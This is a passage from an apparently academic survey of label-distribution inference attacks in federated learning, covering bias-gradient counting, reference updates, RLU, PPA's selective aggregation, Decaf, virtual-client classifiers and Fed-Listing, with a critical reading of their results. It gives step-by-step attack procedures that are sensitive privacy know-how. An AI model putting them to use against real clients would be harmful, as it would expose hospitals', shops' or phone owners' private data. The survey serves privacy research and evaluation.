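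## Using public data to count labels after longer local training

To count labels from bias gradients, the aggregator needs the probabilities that the model gave the client's records, and under FedAvg these change with every local step. Public data help with both problems because the aggregator can run its own labelled records through any model it holds.

### The two unknowns

The same batch of four records has three in class 1, one in class 2 and none in class 3. If the model's mean probabilities on it are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bias gradients are −0.15, +0.05 and +0.10. An attacker who again assumes a probability of one third for each class gets rounded counts of two, one and one. With estimates of 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12 from public data, the attacker gets 2.92, 1.00 and 0.08, which round to the correct counts of three, one and zero.

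An error in an estimated probability becomes an equal error in the estimated share of that class. An error of 0.02 is too small to change the count in a batch of four, but it shifts the count by about five records in a batch of 256. Exact counts therefore require much more accurate probability estimates than rough shares.

The mean probabilities also depend on the mix of labels, which is what the attacker is trying to find out. Suppose the model in the example behaves like this:

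| True class of the record | Probability of class 1 | Probability of class 2 | Probability of class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Three records of class 1 and one of class 2 give means of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But an attacker who averages over a public set with equal numbers of each class gets 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23, and again infers counts of two, one and one. The attacker has to keep the public records of each class separate and find the mix of classes that fits the update.

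Even an untrained model may not give every class the same probability. *Harmful Bias* (Gat and Sharif, 2024) tested a bias-gradient attack that assumes equal probabilities. The attack recovered over 99% of labels on three untrained CIFAR-100 networks but only 33% on a fourth, ResNet32, because its initial weights gave high probabilities to wrong classes.

The second unknown is the drift. If the client takes $u$ steps of plain gradient descent and its bias for class $c$ changes by $\Delta b_c$ in total, then

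$$-\frac{\Delta b_c}{\eta u} = \frac{1}{u}\sum_{s=1}^{u} \bar q_c^{(s)} - \frac{1}{u}\sum_{s=1}^{u} \frac{N_c^{(s)}}{B}$$

where $s$ numbers the steps. The last term is the average share of class $c$ in the batches. For a client that goes through all its data a whole number of times in equal batches, it is the client's label distribution. The term before it averages the model's predictions over all $u$ models.

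Suppose a client has 400 records in the same three-to-one mix, and its mean probabilities move from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03 during training, averaging 0.66, 0.28 and 0.06. An attacker who uses the starting values infers 276, 108 and 16 records. Using the midpoint between the global model's probabilities and those of the client's returned model gives 296, 102 and 2, which is much closer to the true counts of 300, 100 and 0. The midpoint estimate is still not exact because predictions usually change faster at the start of training than at the end.

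### Reference updates from one label at a time

An attacker can measure how each label changes the model instead of estimating probabilities. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning*, trained the current global model separately on public records of each label and kept the resulting changes as references. Their attacker is weaker than an aggregator because it controls one participating client and sees only successive global models. It tries to infer how many of the clients selected in a round hold a given label.

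The method looks at the weights leading into that label's output. Training on the label raises such a weight by $w^+$, and training on another label changes it by $w^-$, which is usually negative. If $m$ clients take part and hold $L$ labels each on average, and $x$ of them hold the label in question, the change $\Delta$ in the averaged global model should satisfy

$$m\Delta = x\,w^+ + (mL - x)\,w^-, \qquad x = \frac{m(\Delta - L\,w^-)}{w^+ - w^-}$$

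The attacker therefore needs rough values of $m$ and $L$, as well as public records of every label. On handwritten digits, $w^+$ averaged about 3.00 and $w^-$ about −0.25. If ten clients hold four labels each and three of them hold the digit 7, the weight changes by (3 × 3.00 − 37 × 0.25)/10, or −0.025. Although the weight falls slightly, the formula still returns the correct count of three. The attack repeats this calculation for many weights, discards those that other labels strongly affect or that give impossible answers, and averages the results from the rest.

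Wang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten of them per round, with three local epochs and batches of 64 or 128. The data were images of digits, everyday objects, facial expressions and skin lesions. The attack's count of clients with a given label was within one of the true number in 91% to 100% of rounds, and in 87% at the largest number of local epochs tested. These figures make the attack look somewhat better than it is, because each client had three to five main labels out of ten, so always guessing four clients would be within one about two-thirds of the time.

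### Estimating one client's label distribution

The same addition works on a single client's update, with shares of records in place of numbers of clients. Ramakrishna and Dán (2022), in *Inferring Class-Label Distribution in Federated Learning*, begin with a case that needs no public data. If the output layer's weights start at zero, the hidden activations cannot affect the logits, and the model gives every record the same probabilities, namely the softmax of the biases, $\sigma(b)$. After one step on all the client's data, the label distribution is exactly

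$$p = \sigma(b) + \frac{\Delta b}{\eta}$$

In their tests, the squared error was below one billionth. FedSGD satisfies the one-step condition, and the server chooses the initial weights. FedAvg generally doesn't satisfy the one-step condition, so they propose four approximations.

The simplest keeps the formula and divides $\Delta b$ by $\eta E$, where $E$ is the number of local epochs. (If the client takes several steps per epoch and averages the loss within each batch, the divisor should be $\eta$ times the number of steps.) It ignores what the model has learned about the inputs. A second estimator trains the model on public records of each class separately, averages the predictions $\bar\sigma_c$ over the epochs, and solves for the shares:

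$$\frac{\Delta b}{\eta E} \approx p - \sum_c p_c\, \bar\sigma_c$$

The other two use reference updates. Write $r_c$ for the change in the biases after $E$ epochs on public records of class $c$ alone. The attacker then looks for the shares that satisfy

$$\Delta b \approx \sum_c p_c\, r_c$$

In the three-class example, one step on class 1 alone changes the biases by 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 times the learning rate, and one step on class 2 alone changes them by −0.3, 0.4 and −0.1 times the learning rate. Leaving out the learning rate, 0.75 of the first change plus 0.25 of the second gives 0.15, −0.05 and −0.10, which is the client's gradient with its sign reversed. The fourth estimator does the same with the output weights. Estimates can be negative or fail to add up to one, so the attacker moves them to the nearest valid distribution.

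Reference updates are less reliable after many training steps. A model trained only on pneumonia scans soon predicts pneumonia for everything, and its biases then hardly change. A model trained on a client's mixed data never reaches that state, so the client's update is no longer a simple sum of one-label updates.

Ramakrishna and Dán tested all four on ten clients with 100 to 3,000 records each, using five local epochs, batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.01. They drew each client's label distribution at random, with every possible mix equally likely. The table gives the sum of squared errors in the estimated shares, averaged over clients, after 20 rounds. The third column gives the expected error from always guessing equal shares when mixes are drawn this way, which is $(T-1)/(T(T+1))$ for $T$ classes.

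| Data set | Classes | Equal shares | Initial biases only | Public predictions | Reference biases | Reference weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.087 | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.082 | 0.204 | 0.446 | 0.169 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0078 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0055 |

On CIFAR-10, the best estimator was typically off by about four percentage points per class, which would be enough to distinguish a hospital that treats many tumours from one that treats few. On MNIST, every estimator did worse than guessing equal shares, although the reference-weights estimator had beaten that guess in the first round, with an error of 0.052. On census data, the estimator without public data did best. Ramakrishna and Dán's estimators beat an earlier method on all four data sets, but on MNIST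 that method is a weaker baseline than guessing equal shares.

These estimators measure the labels that a client trains on, which may differ from the labels it holds. When census clients with very uneven labels repeated records of the rarer class until both classes were equally common, every estimator returned 50%.

### Estimating the model's predictions class by class

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Posterior Probability-based Label Recovery Attack in Federated Learning*, return to counting the labels in one batch. Theirs is the two-probability method that Zhang later developed in a thesis. It works because, even during training, the model's probabilities for a class stay close to the average $q_c^+$ on that class's own records and to $q_c^-$ on all others. A more general version of the formula also covers smoothed labels and other losses:

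$$N_c = B\,\frac{(q_c^- - y^-) - \bar g_c/\varphi_c}{(q_c^- - y^-) - (q_c^+ - y^+)}$$

Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the label values for records in and outside the class, which are 1 and 0 for hard labels. The factor $\varphi_c$ is 1 for ordinary cross-entropy but differs for focal loss, which gives less weight to records the model already classifies well. In the example, $q_1^+$ is 0.7 and $q_1^-$ is 0.3, so the attacker computes the count for class 1 as 4 × (0.3 + 0.15)/(1 + 0.3 − 0.7) = 3, without knowing the mix in advance.

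The thesis tests the method on gradients from single batches, with up to 100 public images per class. Before training, one public image per class was enough for perfect counts. Using 100 images per class instead of one raised accuracy from 76% to 87% after two epochs of training, but only from 68% to 70% after five.

Gat and Sharif's results show how much the public data add. They attacked trained ImageNet classifiers, using ten public images per class to estimate the model's usual confidence in each correct class. On five networks, the attack recovered 78% to 94% of labels. An attacker who had no public images and assumed a confidence of 0.7 for every class recovered 75% to 86%, three to eight points lower depending on the network. Much of the benefit came from knowing roughly how confident the model was overall.

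Neither method models the drift. Gat and Sharif note that the one-step algebra does not strictly hold under FedAvg, but is still a good approximation if the learning rate is small enough that the model changes little between steps.

### Simulating the client's training

Recovering Labels from Local Updates (RLU), by Chen and Vikalo, tries to reconstruct the drift. The attacker needs the two models, the client's training settings, and a small, labeled public dataset.

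It begins with the probabilities $Q_{jc}$ that the model gives class $c$ on records of class $j$, as in the table for the three-class example. When $c$ and $j$ differ, Chen and Vikalo call this the "erroneous confidence", since it is probability given to a wrong class. For one batch, the expected change in a bias is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b_c] = \frac{\eta}{B}\left(N_c \sum_{j \neq c} Q_{cj} - \sum_{j \neq c} N_j\, Q_{jc}\right)$$

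Each record of class $c$ raises the bias by the probability the model wrongly gave to other classes, and every other record lowers it by the probability the model wrongly gave to $c$. For class 1 in the example, the bracket is 3 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.3, or 0.6, and dividing by four gives the expected 0.15. The attacker finds the non-negative shares that add up to one and best fit all these equations.

To estimate $Q$, RLU models the logits for each class as draws from a multivariate normal distribution. The attacker runs the public records of a class through the model, computes the mean and covariance of their logits, draws many artificial sets of logits from that distribution, and averages their softmax probabilities. This lets the attacker use fewer public records and imitate training by shifting the means of the distributions, without the client's intermediate models.

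With several local steps, the calculation runs in a loop:

1. The attacker measures $Q$ on the global model and on the client's returned model, averages the two, and solves for a first guess at the labels in a typical batch.
2. Starting from the global model, it uses this guess to predict how the biases change in one step.
3. It converts the change in each bias into a shift in the corresponding logit, $\Delta\mu_c = \Delta b_c \sum_l \bar h_l^2$. The average hidden activations $\bar h_l$ come from dividing the client's weight changes by its bias changes.
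4. It recalculates $Q$ from the shifted logits and repeats the prediction for every remaining step.
5. It compares the simulated final $Q$ with the one it measured on the returned model, corrects its guess, and runs the simulation again.

Five corrections were enough in the experiments. Step 3 of the simulation shifts a class's logit by the same amount for every record, whatever the record's true class. The simulation can therefore capture the model's growing tendency to predict labels that are common in the client's data, but not its improvement at telling classes apart.

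Chen and Vikalo tested RLU on ten clients with uneven label distributions and 100 public images per class. RLU recovered more than 99% of labels in every setting after one local epoch on an untrained model. The next table shows the share of labels recovered after ten local epochs. Chen and Vikalo gave the same public images to the attacks by Wainakh and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues.

| Data and activation | Batch size | Wainakh and colleagues | Geng and colleagues | Ma and colleagues' 2023 method | RLU |
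|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ReLU | 32 | 93.4% | 64.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 64 | 87.5% | 86.6% | 71.7% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ReLU | 256 | 94.8% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100, SELU | 256 | 1.4% | 84.0% | 68.9% | 90.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ReLU | 256 | 92.1% | 72.3% | 93.7% | 97.6% |

RLU did best in every comparison, but older methods came close in several. On CIFAR-10, RLU recovered 94.6% of the labels but identified which classes were present with only 84.5% accuracy. Cutting the public set from 100 images per class to five lowered its scores by at most 3.1 percentage points.

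RLU's advantage was clearest with optimisers other than plain gradient descent. With momentum, each gradient keeps affecting later steps, so early batches have more influence than later ones. At a momentum weight of 0.9 and ten steps, the first batch has about 6.5 times the influence of the last. To account for this, RLU multiplies each step in its equations by the appropriate weight. When momentum rose from 0.1 to 0.9 on SVHN, RLU's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.6%, while the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' 2023 method fell from 81.9% to 11.4%.

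### Why a 2024 study found the attacks weak

RLU recovered 90% to 98% of labels with batches of 64 and 256 and ten local epochs. But Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) say in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* that label inference has not worked well with several local epochs and batches larger than about 50, and that none of the leading attacks effectively breaches clients' privacy in realistic conditions.

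The two papers tested different things. Zhu and colleagues describe RLU but did not run it. They ran nine attacks that reconstruct images, and judged them by whether the images were recognisable. Of the nine, only DLF had a formula for counting repeated labels over several steps. DLF assumes that the model's predictions change linearly from the global model to the client's.

| | Chen and Vikalo | Zhu and colleagues |
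|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Share of labels recovered | Recognisable images |
| Method for counting labels | RLU and three older methods | Straight-line estimate in DLF |
| Public data | 5 to 100 images per class | None for DLF |
| Batch size | 32 to 256 | 10 or 50 |
| Local steps per round | 10 in the multi-epoch tests | About 8 to 400 |

The number of steps probably matters most for the labels themselves. In Chen and Vikalo's equations, the client draws one batch per "epoch", so ten epochs are ten steps. Zhu and colleagues use "epoch" in its usual sense, a full pass through the data. In their basic setting, a client has about 400 training images and uses batches of ten, so one epoch is 40 steps. Five epochs take 200 steps, and one epoch on ten times as much data takes 400. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, so batch size alone cannot explain the disagreement.

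The learning rate also matters because it sets how far each step moves the model. DLF's label counting worked at a rate of 0.004 but failed at 0.1. Over the same 40 steps, the higher rate allows roughly 25 times as much movement, so a straight line between the start and end of training poorly approximates what happened in between.

One of Zhu and colleagues' tests supports this reading. When each client had only about 50 images and the network had a single hidden layer, DLF produced good reconstructions after about eight training steps. It failed after a similar number of steps with batches of 50, but in that test it had to reconstruct about 400 images from a convolutional network. Reconstructing images is much harder than counting their labels, so the failure is weak evidence about whether a good label-counting method would have worked.

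Zhu and colleagues also object that RLU assumes the client uses the same batch at every step. The simulation does use the same label counts throughout, whereas real batches vary. This should matter less for the total label counts over many batches, where the variation largely averages out, than for the counts in a single batch. Errors in the simulated drift are a more serious concern because they can build up, and neither paper tests RLU over hundreds of steps.

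Other experiments used full local epochs but tested less precise estimates. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, clients took about 25 steps per round on handwritten digits, and in Ramakrishna and Dán's, the largest clients took nearly 60. After that much training, an attacker could often estimate how many clients held a label, or the rough share of each label in one client's data, though the failure on MNIST shows that this does not always work. The evidence for nearly exact counts is limited to about ten steps.

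Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Data*, also report that existing attacks that infer a client's label distribution are sensitive to that client's settings. They propose simulating virtual clients, so that the attacker can learn from complete training runs whose label distributions it already knows.

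## Classifiers that infer the mix of labels a client holds

An aggregator that does not know how many steps a client trained for can mistake one label mix for another. Suppose an untrained model gives each of three classes a probability of one third. One client, whose records are 75% class 1 and 25% class 2, takes one training step on all its data, and its output biases change by 0.417, −0.083 and −0.333 times the learning rate. Another client holds the three classes in shares of 54%, 29% and 17% and takes two small steps. Its biases change by almost exactly the same amounts, so the aggregator cannot tell from them which mix produced the update.

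An unknown optimiser is a bigger problem for the attacker, because with Adam or Adadelta the total change to the model is not a plain sum of gradients that the attacker could separate with linear equations.

Some attackers therefore use simulation instead of equations. The aggregator creates simulated clients from public data, gives each a label mix, trains them, and fits a model that predicts a client's label mix from its update. It doesn't need to derive how Adam turns a label mix into an update, because it can run Adam on the simulated clients and record the results. It can also vary any setting it is unsure of across the simulated clients. But no fitted model could distinguish the two clients above from their biases alone, because the same input would correspond to two different label mixes. The simulated clients must take about as many training steps as the real ones, or the attacker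 must find features that depend less on the number of steps.

### The common procedure

The attacks share most of their steps:

1. The aggregator collects public records that carry the same labels as the training task.
2. It chooses many label mixes, such as equal shares, random shares, mixes with some classes missing and single classes, and draws a simulated client for each.
3. It trains every simulated client from the global model that it sent to the target, with the target's settings or its best guess at them.
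4. It converts each simulated update into a list of features.
5. It fits a model that predicts the mix from the features.
6. It computes the same features from the target's real update and applies the model.

This is shadow training. The fitted model is the attack classifier, although it often returns a set of proportions instead of one label. The idea also applies outside federated learning. *Inferring Class Label Distribution of Training Data from Classifiers* (2022) uses such a classifier, which it calls a meta-classifier, to infer label proportions from a trained model.

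Starting from the real global model matters when the features are individual weights. Two networks that begin from different random weights may use different hidden units to detect the same shape, so a change in a given weight may not mean the same thing in both. Some attacks instead run a separate simulated federation from beginning to end. This is more reliable if the aggregator reuses the initial weights it gave the real clients, or if the features sum the changes over a whole layer.

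### Finding the commonest label by retraining

*PPA* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes the Preference Profiling Attack, which aims to find only the most common or the rarest label in a client's data, rather than the full mix. The most common label might be a shop's best-selling product line. The server trains the client's returned model a little further on public records of one class. The weights hardly change if the client had many records of that class, because the model already predicts it well, and change much more if the client had few.

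The algebra of the output layer gives the reason. Suppose the returned model assigns the right label a probability of 0.9 on public pneumonia scans and 0.3 on public tumour scans. The bias gradient for the true class is then −0.1 for pneumonia and −0.7 for tumours, so retraining on tumours changes the model more. Zhou and colleagues call the total movement the model's sensitivity to class $c$:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i \left|\theta_i - \theta_i^{(c)}\right|$$

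Here $\theta$ is the returned model, $\theta^{(c)}$ is the same model after retraining on class $c$, and $\alpha$ is the server's learning rate for retraining. The server doesn't need the client's learning rate to compute this. The sum runs over only the last convolutional layer. In a test with two handwritten digits and 6,000 training images, the sensitivity to a digit fell linearly as its share rose from 10% to 90%.

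In a federation, the client starts from a model that already reflects everyone's data, which makes the client's own mix of labels harder to infer. The attack classifier therefore takes as input the difference in sensitivity between the model the client received and the one it sent back. To train the classifier, the server pairs each simulated client with another that has the opposite preference, averages their two models, and measures the sensitivity before and after the client trains the averaged model. Using this difference instead of a single model's sensitivity raised the classifier's accuracy from 43% to 85% on handwritten digits and from 71% to 82% on CIFAR-10.

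The server then does something similar to real clients, averaging the target's model with those of a few other clients that seem to have little data from the target's most common class. It sends the result only to the target. Zhou and colleagues call this selective aggregation and describe their server as malicious. An honest-but-curious server would not send different clients different models, although this one forges nothing and the global model loses only about one percentage point of accuracy. Two clients that compared the models they received would notice the difference.

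With ten clients of 4,000 records each and 150 public images per class, the attack correctly identified the most common class in 89.4% of cases on MNIST and 96.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for a random guess. Zhou and colleagues also simulated ten shops with photographs from Products-10K, a collection of goods that Chinese consumers often buy, and the attack was 78% accurate. They simulated users of a social network with RAF-DB, a collection of facial expressions, and accuracy was 88%, compared with 14% for a random guess among the seven expressions.

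These clients had strong preferences. In the social-network test, one expression accounted for 67.5% of the target's photographs. Accuracy exceeded 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the leading class made up more than 40% of the data, but was low when the top two classes had similar shares. (For some of their main tests, Zhou and colleagues state that the leading class held 40% of the records and led the next by 50 percentage points, which is impossible.) Longer local training had little effect on RAF-DB, where average accuracy over four clients was 88% after one local epoch and 87% after 20. The amount of public data mattered more, with accuracy falling from 86% with 150 images per class to 67.5% with 20.

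Preparing the attack took 14 to 79 minutes of simulated training, depending on the data set. The classifier then ran in less than half a second. The server accepts an answer only after the classifier has given it for several rounds in a row.

Under ordinary averaging, the attack was less accurate, and its accuracy depended heavily on what data the clients held. The published percentages therefore overstate what a passive aggregator could achieve with this method. *LPIA* (Bai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adapted the attack to models trained on graphs, using a new measure of sensitivity and a "dual selective aggregation strategy". Like the original attack, it finds only the label with the most or the fewest records.

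### From the top label to the whole mix

*LDIA* (Gu and Bai, 2023) infers the share of every label in a client's data. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server in edge computing, where devices close to the user do the training and a cloud server combines the results. The attack trains a neural network on the changes that different label distributions cause in the output layer's parameters, then uses it to infer the proportions from the models that real clients upload. Gu and Bai report that the attack is effective on various data sets and in different settings.

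LDIA starts from the same numbers as the bias formulas, but its network can use all the output weights together. It can also learn how lengthy training distorts those weights, provided that the simulated clients trained for as long as the real ones. Ma and colleagues consider this dependence on the client's data set size and local training rounds the weakness of all attacks on the output layer, including LDIA.

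Dai, Zhou and Fu (2024) returned to equations in *Decaf*, a passive attack that later classifiers have had to compete with. Decaf adds two refinements to the method of reference updates. It first rules out the classes that the client doesn't have. When activations are never negative, it applies the sign rule to each output weight separately and treats a class as missing if none of its weights has risen.

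The attack also relies on the assumption that a class with no rising weights is absent, which the sign rule does not guarantee. A class that makes up a small share of the records might also have no rising weights. In the earlier batch of four, this would happen to class 2, which has one record, if every record produced the same activations. But real records activate different hidden units, and a single unit that responds mainly to one class can be enough to reveal it. This is probably why Dai and colleagues identified the missing classes correctly in all their tests.

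For the remaining classes, Decaf looks for non-negative multipliers that best reproduce the client's output-layer change $\Delta$. It uses the reference update $r_c$ for each class and one further reference $r_u$, from training on equal amounts of all the remaining classes:

$$\Delta \approx \sum_c a_c\, r_c + a_u\, r_u, \qquad p_c = \frac{a_c + a_u}{\sum_j (a_j + a_u)}$$

Dai and colleagues assume that the server knows the learning rate, but dividing by the total cancels any error in the update's overall size, so a wrong guess about the client's training matters only as far as it changes the update's direction. The mixed reference $r_u$ corrects for the difference between training on one class and training on a mixture. Without it, the attack failed even on clients with equal amounts of every class.

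Dai and colleagues tested Decaf on handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects, facial expressions and skin lesions. Their detailed results don't support their main claim that the error for every class stays below five percentage points if the client has no missing classes. One CIFAR-10 client with all ten classes had 24% of its images in one class, which Decaf estimated at 15.7%. With a larger network, VGG16, the error for one facial expression reached 16 points.

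Decaf is still much more accurate than a guess of equal shares when the mix is uneven. In a test on three MNIST clients that held all ten digits in increasingly unequal amounts, the Manhattan distances between Decaf's estimates and the true mixes were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.26, compared with 0.23, 0.43 and 0.57 for equal shares. Decaf also needed very little public data. On clothing images, two examples per class worked about as well as 30.

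Decaf's estimates lean towards equal shares. For a CIFAR-10 client with three classes in shares of 40%, 10% and 50%, it estimated 37%, 25% and 38%. The mixed reference is a likely cause, since $a_u$ adds the same amount to every class. A competitor using Decaf on a shop would learn which product lines the shop sells and roughly which sell best, but would overestimate the share of slow sellers.

### Tracking accuracy instead of parameters

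The virtual-client attack by Ma and colleagues uses model accuracies as features instead of parameter changes. The aggregator uses public records to measure how accurate each model returned by the client is on every label. A model trained on many examples of a label usually recognises new examples of it well, whereas a model trained on only a few tends to memorise them. Over $E$ rounds and $T$ labels, this gives a table of $E \times T$ accuracies, which Ma and colleagues call temporal generalisation.

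Accuracy also depends on how much data the client has, so the attack first estimates that. The aggregator trains a virtual client on public data and compares the size of its gradient (the square root of the sum of squared entries) with the size of the target's. It doubles the virtual client's data if the gradient is too small and halves the data if the gradient is too large, until the two sizes roughly match. An aggregator that weights clients by their number of records already has this number, so the step is useful only where clients withhold it.

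Doubling and halving can also get stuck between two sizes if one gives too small a gradient and the other too large. The theory behind the estimate is shaky too. Ma and colleagues argue that small data sets produce smaller gradients because noisier gradients partly cancel out, but in their formula the noise increases the gradient's expected squared size. They support the rule by comparing clients with 200 to 2,000 records, but a simpler explanation might be that clients with more data take more steps per epoch, so their models move further.

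Once it has a size, the aggregator creates virtual clients with many label mixes and trains them from the real global model at each round. These clients never send anything to the real federation, so the target cannot notice them. The attack classifier is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order, here the accuracies from each round, and it produces a summary after each one. An attention layer then weights each summary by how informative it is, and the classifier computes the label shares from the weighted average.

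Ma and colleagues created 1,200 clients with 3,000 to 5,000 records each, used 900 to train the classifier and tested it on the other 300. They used three image datasets and AG-News, a dataset of news articles on four topics. They tested nearly equal mixes, in which each label's count was within 10% of an equal share, and very uneven ones. The table compares the classifier's Manhattan distances with Decaf's. The column for equal shares gives the expected distance from guessing that every label has an equal share, assuming that each count in the nearly equal mixes was equally likely to fall anywhere within the 10% range.

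| Label mix | Data set | Equal shares | Decaf | Virtual clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | MNIST | 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| Nearly equal | Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Nearly equal | AG-News | 0.04 | 0.049 | 0.063 |
| Very uneven | MNIST | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.081 |
| Very uneven | Fashion-MNIST | 0.92 | 0.085 | 0.063 |
| Very uneven | FER-2013 | 0.89 | 0.414 | 0.097 |
| Very uneven | AG-News | 1.24 | 0.152 | 0.060 |

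Results on nearly equal mixes are weak evidence for either attack, because guessing equal shares does about as well. Ma and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms the others on these mixes, but Decaf was better on MNIST and AG-News. The results for uneven mixes are much stronger. The virtual-client attack's error was about a tenth of the error from guessing equal shares on every data set, including FER-2013 (facial expressions), where Decaf did much worse.

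Ma and colleagues also tested PPA and an older estimator based on output-layer changes. The older estimator did worse than Decaf in all of these tests, and PPA scored between 1.3 and 1.5 in the nearly equal case. The comparison is unfair to PPA because it treats the classifier's confidence that a label is the most common as that label's predicted share of the client's data. If the classifier is confident, and correct, that pneumonia is the most common label, the comparison counts this as a prediction that almost all of the client's data is labeled pneumonia.

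The test clients came from the same simulation as the clients used to train the classifier, so their data, sizes and training procedure were similar to those in its training set. A real hospital with its own scanners and training settings would be a harder target.

### Clients that hold graphs

Fed-Listing, by Nakarmi and colleagues, applies the full procedure to graph neural networks, which classify each node in a graph by combining its features with those of the nodes it links to. To predict a paper's subject, for example, the network uses the features of that paper and of the papers it cites. The gradient for a label therefore depends on the node itself, its neighbours' features and its number of links, which makes it harder to calculate the label counts directly.

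The aggregator has 20% of each data set as public data. It divides this into subsets, splits each subset among simulated clients, and runs complete federated training on each subset. Some clients get equal shares of the classes, some get random shares, some lack certain classes, and some have only one. Because the public data are limited, the aggregator may use the same record in several of these arrangements. After every round, it records the change in each client's output layer. It joins the changes from all 50 rounds into one list and feeds this list to a network with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units.

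The network learns to minimise a combination of two errors, the average absolute difference between the true and predicted shares and the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} |p_i - \hat p_i| + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{JS}(p, \hat p)$$

The best weight $\lambda$ was 0.05 on two data sets and zero on the other two, so the divergence did nearly all the work.

Nakarmi and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients, which trained using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 32. The data were three citation networks and a network of computer products that Amazon customers bought together. The table gives the Manhattan distances for clients that had randomly assigned classes and used standard graph convolutional networks.

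| Data set | Nodes | Classes | Random guess | Decaf | Fed-Listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7 | 0.471 | 0.796 | 0.183 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 3 | 0.582 | 0.812 | 0.093 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 6 | 0.336 | 0.244 | 0.107 |
| Amazon Computers | 13,752 | 10 | 1.050 | 0.953 | 0.225 |

Fed-Listing was clearly best here, but it was much less reliable when one class made up all or most of a client's data. It had a smaller distance than both Decaf and the random guess in only four of eight such tests, although Nakarmi and colleagues present these cases as a particular strength.

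Decaf's scores in this study are surprisingly poor. When a client holds only one class, Decaf should infer its label mix exactly, because ruling out the missing classes leaves a single answer. It did so in Dai and colleagues' experiments, but on the graph data its distances for such clients ranged from 1.0 to 1.9. Nakarmi and colleagues had adapted the code from images to graphs, so their version may not be a fair test of the method.

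Fed-Listing's own figures are also inconsistent. For Amazon clients with a single class, the main results give a distance of 0.860, but a separate comparison of input layers gives 1.731 for what appears to be the same attack. On Cora, the main results for random shares and for one missing class are identical on all three measures, which looks like a copying error. The separate comparison gives 0.543 instead of 0.183 for the missing class. The advantage on random mixes is large enough to hold despite these inconsistencies, but smaller differences may not be meaningful.

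In the same comparison, the output layer was usually the better input. On the Amazon data, it has 4,800 numbers over all the rounds, against almost three million for the whole network. Training the attack classifier on the output layer took 0.4 seconds instead of 184, and the results were better for most label mixes. The useful information about labels seems to be concentrated in that layer. A convolutional classifier with about 1.7 million parameters was no more accurate than the simple one with 39,000.

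*EC-LDA* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents the active attack that Nakarmi and colleagues used for comparison. The attack's Manhattan distance never exceeded 0.09 in these tests.

### What each attack recovers and has to know

| Attack | Recovers | Features | Tampers with training | Knowledge of the client's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | Commonest or rarest labels | Movement when retrained on each class | Yes | Enough to simulate typical clients |
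| LDIA | All shares | Output-layer changes | No | Data set size and local training rounds, according to Ma and colleagues |
| Decaf | All shares | Output-layer changes, compared with reference updates | No | Learning rate |
| Virtual clients | All shares | Accuracy on each label, round by round | No | Training procedure; the attack estimates the data set size |
| Fed-Listing | All shares | Output-layer changes over 50 rounds | No | Training procedure and type of network |

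All five attacks need public data with the right labels. *Data distribution inference attack in federated learning via reinforcement learning support* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents another attack, which estimates the data distribution of the whole federation instead of one client's. It adjusts an invented distribution until it resembles that of the data used to train the global model.

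Simulation removes the need for a formula, but the attacker still has to simulate something close to what the client did. The published studies do little to test what happens when the simulation differs from the real client. The virtual-client attack was tested on clients from its own simulation, and Nakarmi and colleagues used the same type of graph network in the simulated and real federations. Neither study trained an attack classifier on clients that used one optimiser and tested it on clients that used another. PPA's results after one and 20 local epochs come closest to testing varied settings, but they cover four clients and a server that chose which models to send them. It is still largely unknown how well a passive attack would work if the attacker guessed the client's settings wrongly.

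## Classifiers that infer a sensitive label the model is not trained to predict

Attack classifiers can also infer facts outside the training task, such as the gender of a person whose phone helps train an emotion recognition model. No bias gradient gives the count of such a label, so the attacker has to learn from public data how the label changes an update.

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that inferring a property of a training set is usually a minor threat to privacy. For example, learning that a model's training images mostly show white men reveals little about any one of those men. He makes an exception for federated clients whose data describe only one or a few people, such as a phone that trains on its owner's health measurements, because a property of that training set is a fact about the owner.

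### Properties unrelated to the task

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed that updates can reveal properties unrelated to what the model is learning. The attacker is another participant that sees only successive global models and subtracts its own contribution from each change between them. With two participants, this leaves the other's gradient. The two-party results therefore also apply to an honest-but-curious aggregator that sees a client's FedSGD updates.

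In each round, the attacker uses the current global model to compute two gradients, one from a batch of its own photographs with the property, such as the person wearing glasses, and one from a batch without it. After many rounds it has a large set of labelled gradients. It shortens each gradient by keeping only the largest value in every block of entries, then trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the results. Training took less than a minute on average and didn't need a graphics processor.

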